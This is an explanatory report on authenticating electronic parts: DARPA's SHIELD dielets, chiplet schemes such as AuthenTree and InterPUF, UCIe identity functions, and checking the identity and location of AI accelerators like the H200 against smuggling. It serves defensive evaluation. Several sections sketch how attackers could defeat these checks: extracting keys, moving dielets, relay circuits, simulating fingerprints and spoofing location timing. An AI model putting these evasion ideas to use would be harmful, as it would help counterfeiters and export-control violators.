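| Range | Close to the dielet | SRI completed checks but gives no distance |
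| Time | Immediate | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Tamper detection | "100 percent assurance" | Draper measured responses to heat and X-rays, but gives no detection rate for a moved dielet |

The cost figure is the least certain. Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* described one cent as a target in January 2019, when DARPA was testing two prototypes. Three months later, the abstract of Leef's (2019) keynote *Using Advanced Electronics to Secure Supply Chains* gave a unit cost of around one cent. Leef told AFCEA that a dielet cost less than a penny, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security chips. Both of Leef's figures probably refer to the expected price in mass production, because the program had made only prototypes. They also exclude the readers, the server, and either the special package or the extra trip to a SHIELD facility, which could easily cost more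 than the dielet.

The evidence on tampering is incomplete for a different reason. Draper's measurements show that its sensor responds to heat and radiation, but the system's security depends on how often a skilled attacker can move a dielet without setting off an alarm. If attackers succeed 10% of the time, the counter and careful server checks make large-scale fraud risky. If they succeed 80% of the time, an attacker has about an 11% chance of selling ten moved dielets without an alarm. The planned trial with deliberately inserted counterfeits could have measured this rate, but the public descriptions of SHIELD don't report it.

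AFCEA reported in 2019 that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, meaning a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. DARPA was looking for partners to put it into use. Leef mentioned a large defence contractor, a future military platform and some semiconductor companies that might license the technology, but named none of them.

### After the program

DARPA's next program in this area, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), started in 2019. It was to develop design software that builds security circuits into new chips and lets the designer weigh protection against size, speed and power. It addressed reverse engineering, hidden malicious circuits and attacks that extract secrets from a chip's emissions, as well as supply-chain fraud. An identity built into the working chip avoids SHIELD's problem of a missing link between the dielet and its host, but it can't be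 added to existing parts.

Some development of dielets continued. A US patent from January 2023, *System and method for providing security services*, describes a SHIELD dielet that would also generate and manage encryption keys for the device around it. The patent is not evidence that anyone makes or sells such a dielet.

DARPA now lists SHIELD as complete and no longer maintains its page. As of December 2026, no public report is known of a dielet in a production part. A classified military system could be using them unannounced, but an ordinary component buyer is unlikely to find a SHIELD dielet in the package.

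## Checking the separate dies inside one package

Many modern packages hold several working dies, called chiplets, on a base layer of wiring called an interposer. As with a SHIELD dielet, a match on one chiplet shows only that this chiplet is present. Somebody may still have replaced a memory stack, another processor die or the interposer.

Few packages mix suppliers so far. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) report in *2.5D Root of Trust* that one company designs nearly all the chiplets in existing packages of this kind and another manufactures them, but they expect cost savings to bring in many more companies soon. Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter (2025) warn in *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures* that a counterfeit or malicious chiplet could then enter a package. They also warn that attackers can find and probe the links between dies more easily than wires within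 one die.

### Where to put the check

Most designs add a security chiplet. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* describes a single authority that decides which chiplets to trust, and every other chiplet has to prove its identity. But a counterfeit security chiplet could approve anything. Williams and colleagues point out that even a genuine one can inspect only the messages that reach it.

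One proposal is to put the security circuits in the interposer, which carries all the traffic between chiplets. An interposer needs only an old process, such as 65 or 90 nm, so a trusted domestic factory could make it even if the chiplets come from elsewhere. Alternatively, several chiplets can check each other, so that an attacker has to corrupt more than one.

One research team has worked on both alternatives using *multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The team's first scheme, *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025), removed the security chiplet but still left the final decision to one chiplet belonging to the integrator, the company that assembles the system.

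### AuthenTree: chiplets that check each other

*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads the decision over several of the integrator's chiplets:

1. Each chiplet produces a signature that is hard to copy, such as a PUF response, and hashes it. A fresh random number in each session prevents replays.
2. The integrator's chiplets check each other.
3. Those that pass form a group that checks the other companies' chiplets. The group splits the secret data into shares, so that no member holds all of it, and a minimum number of members must agree.
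4. If a chiplet fails, a different group checks it again, over different wiring if possible. The group rejects a chiplet that fails on every route. Failure on only some routes points to faulty wiring.

An attacker who swaps one of the integrator's chiplets therefore can't use it to approve a counterfeit. The scheme protects less well against the integrator itself, because a single company presumably designs all the checking chiplets and could put the same backdoor into each.

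Tashdid and colleagues don't explain how the group in AuthenTree keeps the shares secret while using them. A signature of 1011 can be split into 0110 and 1101, whose XOR is 1011, and each share alone looks random. But a hash mixes all the bits of its input, so the group can't hash the shares separately and combine the results. It has to either reassemble the signature, which exposes it, or run an encrypted calculation. SAFE-SiP included such a calculation, but Tashdid and colleagues dropped it from AuthenTree to save power, arguing that hashing is enough.

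The paper also reports that leaving out one share changes the final hash completely, and presents this as a defence because sabotage can't go unnoticed. However, one faulty or malicious member can therefore make every genuine chiplet fail authentication. In a true threshold scheme, any large enough group would get the same result. A chiplet with a noisy PUF also has to correct its errors before hashing.

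### InterPUF: a fingerprint in the wiring

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) puts the fingerprint in the interposer. The method needs a reconfigurable interposer, whose switches can change the routes between chiplets. Most interposers have fixed wiring, and reconfigurable ones are still a research subject.

The fingerprint comes from races between two signals, as in an arbiter PUF, but the signals travel along equal-length routes across the interposer.

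1. At enrolment, the interposer runs hundreds of races, keeps those with steady results and hashes these results into a 256-bit digest.
2. Each chiplet hashes its identity number and a secret from its maker together with this digest. The interposer stores the result, called a commitment.
3. At each later check, the interposer confirms that its races are still stable and picks a fresh random number.
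4. The interposer and the chiplet jointly recalculate the commitment. If it matches the stored one, the interposer accepts the chiplet and logs a one-time token.

Because the digest is part of the commitment, a genuine chiplet should fail if somebody moves it to another interposer.

Tashdid and colleagues expect 320 to 640 races from a mesh of 16 × 16 routing tiles, with 60 to 80% of them stable. In the worst case that leaves 192 bits, fewer than the 256 they want. Races that share wire are not independent, so the digest may be easier to guess than a random one of the same length.

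Noise is a more serious problem. In simulation, repeated readings agreed in 98.2% of bits. At that rate, all 256 bits would be right less than 1% of the time, and a single error gives a different digest. The interposer therefore needs much steadier races or error correction, but the helper data used for error correction is optional in the design. If the interposer stores the digest instead, its identity is no more secure than the memory holding it.

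### Looking for added delay

InterPUF includes a separate test for hidden changes to the wiring. Each switch along a route has a straight setting and a slower, crossed one. The interposer sets all switches on routes A and B to crossed and records which route is faster. If A is faster, the interposer sets B's switches to straight one by one until B is consistently faster. The number of switches changed is the route pair's threshold.

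If each change saves B 3 picoseconds and A leads by 7, B wins after three changes, which save 9. Adding a circuit that delays B by 12 picoseconds increases A's lead to 19 and raises the threshold from three changes to seven. The interposer compares the threshold with the enrolled value and with the thresholds of other route pairs.

A delay of 1 picosecond would leave the threshold at three. A delay of 12 picoseconds on both routes would also leave it at three, because the race measures only the difference between the routes. Tashdid and colleagues report no trial of this test, so the smallest delay it can detect in practice is unknown.

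### What the joint calculation hides

InterPUF's joint calculation is a *garbled circuit*, a method from the 1980s. The following steps show how it would compare one bit from the interposer with one bit from the chiplet:

1. The interposer picks a random label for each possible value of each bit, and for each of the two results, "same" and "different".
2. For each of the four combinations of bits, it encrypts the correct result's label using the two matching input labels. It shuffles these four entries and sends them to the chiplet with the label for its own bit.
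3. The chiplet gets the label for its bit through *oblivious transfer*, an exchange in which it receives one of two labels and the interposer doesn't learn which.
4. With these two labels, the chiplet can decrypt only one entry. It returns the label inside, and only the interposer knows what that label means.

The real circuit contains two full hash calculations, and its encrypted entries take up 0.6 to 1 megabyte. The interposer learns whether the commitment matches and receives the token, but it doesn't learn the chiplet's secret. The calculation also hides the digest and the stored commitment from the chiplet, which is less useful because the chiplet needed the digest at enrolment to calculate the commitment.

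Tashdid and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol, though either may try to learn the other's data. This assumption matters most for the interposer. The chiplet can't tell which calculation the encrypted entries contain, so a malicious interposer could send a circuit that outputs the chiplet's secret. A counterfeit chiplet gains less by breaking the protocol, because it would have to guess a random label to fake a match.

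A digital signature backed by a certificate from the chiplet's maker offers similar privacy and is simpler, although the signing circuit is larger than a hash circuit. Tashdid and colleagues put the delay of a competing scheme that uses quantum-resistant cryptography at 1 to 10 milliseconds, which would hardly matter at start-up.

### What the reported figures cover

| | AuthenTree | InterPUF |
|---|---|---|
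| Added area in each chiplet | 0.48–2.02% | 0.48–2.02% |
| Added area in the interposer | None | 0.05–0.23% of the chiplet's area |
| Added power | 0.13–1.83% | 0.13–1.83% in the chiplet, plus 0.005–0.072% in the interposer |
| Time | Less than 1 microsecond | 2 nanoseconds for a race, 32 for a hash, and 5–30 microseconds for the joint calculation |
| Basis | Five circuit designs | Five circuit designs and five simulated chips |

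AuthenTree's abstract gives an area overhead as low as 0.48%, a power overhead under 0.5% and a latency below 1 microsecond on five benchmark systems. Four of the five meet the power figure. The benchmarks are open-source chip designs, not packages with several chiplets, and two of them, CVA6 and Ariane, are versions of the same processor. The added circuit always takes up about 0.007 square millimetres, which would be 0.007% of a 100-square-millimetre chiplet. The latency figure is based on one hash, which takes 96 clock cycles.

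InterPUF's abstract gives a latency of tens of nanoseconds, but that figure excludes the joint calculation. Even at 30 microseconds each, checking 32 chiplets one after another would take only about a millisecond.

The area figures are more doubtful. For each benchmark, InterPUF's chiplet circuit has the same area and power as AuthenTree's, which contains no garbling logic, so InterPUF's figures probably omit the circuits for the joint calculation. In SAFE-SiP, which included garbling, the security circuit was 14 times as large and raised power consumption by up to 34%.

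All these figures come from circuit-design software. InterPUF's simulation represents manufacturing variation with random numbers, so it can't show how much real interposers vary. It represents the effects of heat and voltage with occasional random bit flips. In a real package, a hot processor could slow all the routes beneath it at once, which independent bit flips don't capture. Tashdid and colleagues have not tested ageing and acknowledge that they still need to build a prototype. AuthenTree assumes a reliable signature, so its results don't measure the effects of heat, ageing or manufacturing variation.

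The team also tried to predict InterPUF's responses with logistic regression. After training on 8,000 challenge-response pairs, the program predicted 46.7% of responses correctly, no better than guessing. But the test was too small to show much, because the simulated design combines at least four arbiters and Becker lists 12,000 pairs for breaking four 64-stage arbiters. InterPUF's better protection is that raw responses never leave the interposer.

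### A swapped die, a malicious die and a hidden relay

| Case | AuthenTree | InterPUF |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a chiplet | Should fail, if the expected signature came from the chiplet's maker | Should fail after enrolment, but could pass if the swap came earlier |
| A genuine chiplet has a malicious design | Passes | Passes |
| A device sits between two genuine dies | Passes if it forwards messages unchanged | Fails only if the device delays one route noticeably more than the other |

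In InterPUF, a chiplet's identity number and secret never leave it, even at enrolment, so the integrator can't compare them with the maker's records. A counterfeit already in the package could be enrolled with a made-up number and secret, then pass every later check. InterPUF avoids this problem by assuming that enrolment is trusted. A chiplet maker could solve it by certifying each chiplet's public key at wafer test, before the chiplet goes to the packaging plant.

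Both schemes explicitly exclude maliciously designed chiplets, because a chiplet with a backdoor still has the right secret. Williams and colleagues describe what such a chiplet could do in a system where chiplets keep copies of shared data. It watches for an address and claims exclusive ownership of it, which cancels the other chiplets' copies. It then collects the confirmations and writes false data to memory. These messages look legitimate to the rest of the system.

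Checkers in a trusted interposer can monitor a chiplet's behaviour by comparing each of its memory requests with a list of the regions it may use. If a request falls outside those regions, the checkers stop the system. On a 64-core design, this slowed programs by about 4% on average. A malicious chiplet can still misuse data that it has permission to read.

A dishonest factory could add a circuit to a link between dies, and the interposer is probably the most practical place to hide it. The circuit could forward every authentication message unchanged, so both dies would pass, and then read or alter the data that follows. AuthenTree's checks over different routes reveal broken links, but not a tampered link that works normally during the check. To protect their data, the dies can agree on a secret key while they authenticate each other, then use it to encrypt and verify all later traffic.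 The circuit could still block messages, but it could no longer read them or change them unnoticed.

### Identity functions in the UCIe standard

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for connecting chiplets from different companies. Das Sharma's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* describes optional management functions in which a component called the management director discovers and configures the chiplets and serves as the root of trust for managing them. Software can also read vendor and device numbers for a chiplet's test and debugging functions to help it choose a driver, but a counterfeiter could copy these numbers as easily as a printed serial number.

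UCIe 4.0, released on 12 November 2026, added a way to verify the state of each chiplet. UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* describes a protected module in each chiplet, the Chiplet Trust Agent, which derives keys together with a central Security Director. The director can use these keys to verify a chiplet's state at start-up and during operation, including whether the chiplet is in manufacturing, in normal use or at the end of its life. UCIe 4.0 also protects management messages against unauthorised changes, according to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*.

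This design follows the model of a central security chiplet, the director. The director can identify an individual chiplet only if each one has its own key. Because the director and the chiplets share these keys, anyone who takes over the director can imitate the chiplets.

In all of these schemes, the check happens inside the package, so a counterfeit package could report that every die passed. The buyer therefore needs a signed report from a component whose certificate the buyer can verify, together with the maker's signed list of the dies that belong in that package.

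## Authenticating AI accelerators

An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, already has a cryptographic identity, so a verifier can authenticate it without a PUF or a dielet. Most component buyers only want to know whether a part is genuine, but governments that restrict exports of AI accelerators also want to know whether a genuine accelerator is still where its licence allows. The owner may have reasons to hide its location.

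### The key inside a current GPU

During manufacture, Nvidia gives each GPU of its Hopper and Blackwell generations its own private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The key is part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that hide a cloud customer's data from the company running the server. A check has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
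2. The GPU hashes its firmware and settings and puts the hashes in a report with the random number.
3. The GPU signs the report, which makes it an attestation.
4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root key and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with those Nvidia publishes for approved firmware.

A passed attestation check shows that the report was signed with an enrolled GPU's key. If nobody has extracted that key, the GPU itself signed the report and is running approved firmware. The check therefore exposes a cheaper GPU relabelled as an H200. But the signature comes from the processor die, so it does not show who made the memory stacks beside it.

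Nvidia did not design Confidential Computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, according to an August 2025 Nvidia white paper cited in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). Tee and Happel name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract the key, though they report no extraction from an Nvidia GPU. Researchers with physical access have defeated attestation on some confidential-computing systems.

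Leaving out such attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears other customers and curious administrators. The omission matters much more when the GPU's owner is the suspect, because a smuggler can keep the GPU for years and take it to any laboratory.

### Genuine chips in the wrong country

PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, whose machines end up with cloud providers and data centres. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer".

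Smuggled GPUs that come from Nvidia's own production pass any test of whether they are genuine. To recognise one as smuggled, a verifier needs a registry that lists each GPU's identity, owner and approved site. The verifier also has to repeat the check, because a GPU that passes on delivery day may be somewhere else a month later.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's account of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, suggests that a chipmaker may have trouble inspecting its chips after they ship. The Korea Times reports that computers with Nvidia chips often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Nvidia investigated shipments to Megaspeed, got the impression that the company did not want it to look in all the boxes, and put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The US Justice Department is also investigating.

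A GPU in storage has no power to sign anything, so a registry can't distinguish it from one that has been smuggled to China and kept offline. Suppose a registry covers a million GPUs, 2% of them send no signature in a given month for ordinary reasons, and smugglers have disconnected another 1,000. If an inspector picks GPUs at random from those with missing signatures, about one in 21 will have been smuggled. Requiring owners to report storage and repairs in advance, and to switch on every new GPU within a month, would make a missing signature stronger evidence of smuggling.

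### What people want the identity for

The least controversial use is detecting substituted parts. A data-centre owner who sends a server for repair can record each GPU's certificate beforehand and check that the same GPUs come back. The owner wants the check to be accurate, so the weakness against physical attack matters less, although a repair company with a good laboratory could still defeat it.

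A registry and location checks serve export control, but they depend on owners who may not want to cooperate. The Chip Security Act is the US bill closest to these ideas. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States should export advanced AI chips only if it is confident that the Chinese military will not get them.

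Inspectors could also use such identities to verify agreements on AI development. Tee and Happel want their method to help with international monitoring of AI chips. If two countries agreed to limit the computing power they use for training, inspectors would have to count accelerators, and individual identities would let them avoid counting the same GPUs twice if a country moved them between sites. Inspectors could not use these identities to find a hidden data centre of unregistered accelerators.

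### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

By 3 December 2026, the bill had not become law. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists it among four chip-export bills that lawmakers were promoting and reports that Republicans wanted to attach new restrictions to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December. The head of an advocacy group quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

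The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require any technology. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters could have to use on-site audits, legal attestations (written assurances from a company, not signatures from a GPU) or location trackers. CBO expects the government to need ten more employees for the work, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, so exporters or their customers would presumably have to organise the audits themselves.

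Rehman (2026) criticises the committee's version of the bill as too slow and too lenient in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman has no legal training, but quotes the relevant passages. The bill lists "periodic" audits as one option, and an owner who knows when auditors will come can move GPUs in or out beforehand. It also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants this record to be mandatory, both for enforcement and for later treaties.

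The deadlines also affect which technologies could qualify. According to Rehman, exported chips would need a first set of mechanisms within a year of enactment, using techniques already feasible on the day the bill is enacted. The department would then have two years to assess more advanced mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill passed in December 2026, a research prototype might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

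Supporters and opponents disagree about whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could implement the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. When Foster was preparing the bill in 2025, independent experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

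Both sides may be right, because building a location check is much easier than building one that a determined owner can't fool. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres and could indicate which country a GPU is in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A tool that customers run for their own benefit is unlikely to prevent smuggling, because a smuggler can leave it switched off.

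Foster's original plan was harder to evade. He told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Keeping a GPU off the network would not defeat this lock, because the GPU would not work without permission. However, the permission system would become a target, since anyone who took it over could shut down legitimate data centres. CBO's summary of the committee's version does not mention this lock.

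A Chinese company can get around the export rules by renting Nvidia GPUs in a foreign data centre over the internet. Even a perfect location check would miss this, because the GPUs are where they should be. Another of the four bills, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with this case.

### Measuring distance by delay

In the location checks that Tee and Happel describe, a trusted server sends the GPU a message and times the answer. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the message and answer together can have covered at most 800 km, so the GPU is no more than 400 km away by cable. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

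Delaying a GPU's answer can make it appear farther from a server than it is, but not closer, so a server near the approved site provides the best evidence of its location. Network faults can also delay the answer, so the server should try several times and keep the fastest result.

The check locates whatever device answers, which may not be the GPU. A smuggler can't pass the check by forwarding each message to a smuggled GPU, because the detour adds delay. But a smuggler who has extracted the GPU's key can load it into an ordinary computer at the approved site. That computer will answer on time with a valid signature while the GPU runs in another country. Tee and Happel therefore propose to identify the GPU by a fingerprint that nobody can load into another device.

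### A race between the parts of a GPU

Work on GPU fingerprints began as research into web privacy. DrawnApart (2022) showed that a web page could distinguish computers with identical hardware and software by small speed differences between the parts of their GPUs. In 2025, Hohentanner and colleagues did something similar through WebGPU, a newer interface that lets web pages run general calculations on a GPU.

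According to Tee and Happel, Hohentanner and colleagues had many threads (small parallel programs) race to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The number each thread reads shows its place in the order of arrival. Small hardware differences affect the order, so different GPUs tend to produce different lists of numbers.

Tee and Happel adapted this race for data-centre GPUs. Such a GPU contains many similar processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors. In their version:

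1. The GPU runs a warm-up program.
2. A seed, which is a number chosen by the verifier, determines which thread in each block takes part in a round and how long it waits before it starts.
3. The chosen threads race to the counter, and each records the number it reads.
4. The GPU repeats this for many rounds, with new threads and delays each time, and regularly brings all blocks back into step.
5. The program joins the recorded numbers into one fingerprint.

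To compare two fingerprints, the verifier adds up the differences between corresponding numbers. The table shows a made-up example with three blocks and two rounds.

| | Round 1: A | B | C | Round 2: A | B | C | Distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 at enrolment | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| GPU 1 later | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPU 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

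The seed acts as a challenge, as in a strong PUF, so the verifier needs a new one for each check. There must also be too many possible seeds to try them all in advance. With a 32-bit seed, one GPU taking 2.9 seconds per seed would need almost 400 years to try them all.

Every seed the verifier plans to use must be enrolled before the GPU leaves the factory. Tee and Happel enrolled each seed with eight runs, which took about 23 seconds. Enrolling enough seeds for weekly checks over five years, with a new seed each time, would take about an hour and 40 minutes per GPU. The verifier must keep the resulting table secret, as with any strong PUF.

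### 24 GPUs, 480 runs

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs from the cloud provider vast.ai and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, making 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs for enrolment and the other two for checking, and combined the results over the possible splits. A check counted as correct if the closest enrolled fingerprint came from the same GPU.

| Method | Correctly identified | 95% confidence interval |
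|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

The second run helps because a GPU's readings usually resemble each other, but occasionally one differs a lot. If these bad readings occur independently in 1.2% of runs, both runs will be bad in only about one in 7,000 checks. A registry of 100,000 GPUs checked monthly would then have about 14 false alarms a month instead of 1,200. But if heat or a busy server causes the bad readings, the second run is likely to be bad too.

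In a separate test, Tee and Happel collected fingerprints from eight GPUs with 16 seeds each. Different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, so an owner can't replay an earlier fingerprint in response to a new seed. But software might still be trained to predict the fingerprint for a new seed, as it can be for an arbiter PUF.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The lower limit of 98.5% would be correct for 240 successes in 240 independent trials, but all the runs came from the same 24 GPUs. If a defect affects individual GPUs, as an unstable fingerprint would, finding no failures among 24 GPUs is compatible with the defect occurring in up to 12% of GPUs.

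A similar limit applies to confusions between GPUs. Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, finding no confusion among them would be consistent with a confusion rate of about 1%. At that rate, a smuggler with 100 other GPUs would have a 63% chance of owning at least one that could stand in for a particular missing GPU. Using several seeds would lower the risk, but less so if GPUs that look alike with one seed also tend to look alike with the others.

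Choosing the closest match is also easier than the task a real verifier faces, because even a fingerprint from a GPU that was never enrolled has a closest match. To reject a decoy, the verifier must set a maximum distance, which is hard because genuine GPUs occasionally give bad readings. Tee and Happel show that distances between fingerprints from the same GPU are mostly well separated from distances between fingerprints from different GPUs, but they do not report how often a threshold would reject a genuine GPU or accept a false one.

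It is also unclear what the fingerprint measures. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error because the details of Nvidia's design are secret. Some of the difference between GPUs might come from blocks that the factory switched off because of defects, and other GPUs could have the same blocks switched off. Some might come from the rented server's cooling or clock settings instead of the GPU. Moving the same GPUs between servers and measuring them again would show whether the server contributes to the difference.

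### Three seconds is a long time

The race takes about 2.9 seconds, which weakens the location check. The verifier finds the travel time by subtracting the expected running time from the total, so a smuggler who runs the program slightly faster than expected can use the saved time to answer from farther away.

| Time saved | Milliseconds | Extra distance by fibre, one way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 290 km |
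| 1% | 29 | 2,900 km |
| 5% | 145 | 14,500 km |
| 7% | 203 | 20,300 km |

Ordinary variation in the running time has the same effect, because the verifier must allow for it. Tee and Happel don't report how much the time varies. If it varies by 1%, the verifier must allow for 2,900 km, while Singapore is only about 2,600 km from Shenzhen in a straight line. If the running time were cut by 7%, a GPU could answer from almost anywhere on Earth. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might achieve such savings by overclocking the GPU (running it above its rated speed) or improving the program.

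With a shorter race of 29 milliseconds, a 1% variation in timing would correspond to only 29 km. But a shorter race has fewer rounds, so the fingerprint would contain less information and more noise. Signing with the GPU's key takes very little time by comparison, so a key is better for measuring distance, although a fingerprint protects better against key theft. Simply combining the two doesn't solve the problem, because a decoy at the approved site could use a stolen key to answer the signature request and forward the fingerprint request to the distant GPU.

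### What nobody has tested

Tee and Happel call their program a proof of concept. They have not tested whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts, changes in temperature or years of use. For memory-based PUFs, temperature and ageing alone can multiply the error rate. Tee and Happel suggest enrolling each GPU under several conditions or correcting for predictable changes.

The largest gap is that an adversary might simulate the GPU. Its owner can run the program with any seed and collect about 30,000 fingerprints a day, each containing many races. Becker copied a commercial tag's arbiter PUF from 1,024 challenge-response pairs. A GPU is far more complicated, but the race may depend mainly on a few delays for each block, and a simulator fitted to those delays might predict the other fingerprints. It would have almost three seconds to calculate each one, and would only have to match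 the expected fingerprint as closely as the real GPU usually does.

Tee and Happel propose developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret until the verifier needs them, so that an adversary can't prepare a simulation. The maker would still have to run every program on each GPU before selling that GPU. Secrecy wouldn't stop a smuggler who has enough time to forward an unfamiliar program to the real GPU and return its answer.

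### Comparing the options

A maker of future accelerators can choose among several ways to identify them. The table groups dielets with surface scans because both identify the package.

| | Key in fuses | Key from an on-die PUF | Dielet or surface scan | Timing fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass proves | A device with this die's key answered | A device with this die's key answered | The enrolled dielet or surface is present | This GPU probably answered, if nobody can simulate it |
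| When someone can check it | When the GPU is on, from anywhere | When the GPU is on, from anywhere | Also when the GPU is off or dead, but only up close | When the GPU is on and free for a few seconds |
| New silicon | None for current Nvidia GPUs | A PUF circuit, or SRAM that the chip can read before clearing it | None in the GPU die, but a dielet needs space in the package | None |
| Effect of a board repair | None, if the die stays | None, if the helper data survives | Heat may trip a dielet's sensor, and cleaning may scratch the surface | Unknown |
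| Effect of replacing the die | New identity | New identity | The old identity may survive | New fingerprint |
| Strongest known attack | Reading antifuses with an ion beam, shown on a 40 nm microcontroller | Freezing a chip and reading its registers, shown on 28 nm FPGAs | Moving a dielet after testing it secretly, or putting another die under the enrolled surface | None published, but nobody has reported a serious attempt |

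Experts have attacked fuses and PUFs for years, but the H200 timing fingerprint dates from 2026, so its last entry should not count in its favour. Its advantage is that it runs on GPUs already in service, although if the first measurement takes place after the sale, the owner could be dishonest from the start.

Repairs create an opportunity for fraud with every option. If a GPU dies, the repair company fits another one and the registry has to replace the old identity with the new one. A smuggler can report a working GPU as dead and ask for the same change. The registry should therefore require the owner to return the dead GPU, but a dead GPU can't sign anything or run a race. A dielet or a surface scan would be most useful here, because an inspector can use either without powering the GPU. An inspector could also check boxed GPUs this way, after opening the box and either removing the heat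 sink or bringing a reader close enough.

A PUF would do more against counterfeiters than against smugglers, because the two can use different attacks from the table. A counterfeiter who sells cheaper GPUs as H200s can take keys from scrapped H200s, and so can use an attack that destroys the chip. A smuggler has to leave the key behind and ship a working GPU. The antifuse attack destroys the chip, so the smuggler has to read the key while the chip is running, when a PUF protects it no better than fuses do.

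### What a $30,000 part changes

SHIELD aimed for a dielet that cost less than a cent because it was meant to protect cheap parts as well as expensive ones. For a $30,000 accelerator, a protection budget of 1% would be $300. That could pay for measures that would not make sense for a one-dollar microcontroller, such as active tamper sensors, enrolment at several temperatures, or a technician who opens the server and inspects the package.

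The attacker can also spend more. Suppose a buyer in a restricted country pays $10,000 above the normal price, preparing a non-destructive attack costs $20,000, and each extraction costs another $5,000. A smuggler would lose $5,000 on three GPUs but earn almost $5 million on 1,000. These figures are invented, and a non-destructive attack on a current accelerator may cost far more. But a government that wants the computing power for its military may not need to make a profit.

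SHIELD's other deterrent, the risk of exposure, is stronger. If moving a dielet trips its sensor 90% of the time, a smuggler who leaves 100 dummy GPUs with moved dielets can expect about 90 alarms at the next inspection. But $3 million worth of GPUs would justify paying for practice, and if practice cut the alarm rate to 1%, the smuggler would have a 37% chance of moving all 100 dielets without an alarm. A maker considering dielets for accelerators should therefore have an independent laboratory try to move them, with a budget that reflects the price of the GPUs.

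For accelerators already in use, the most practical check combines the existing key with unannounced inspections. A server near the approved site can request a signed response from each GPU every day at almost no cost. Inspectors can then choose GPUs at random, watch them unplugged and reconnected to the inspectors' own computer, and repeat the attestation there. If 5% of the GPUs at a large site are decoys, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would also run a demanding calculation that only a real accelerator can finish in time, which would expose an ordinary computer using a stolen key.
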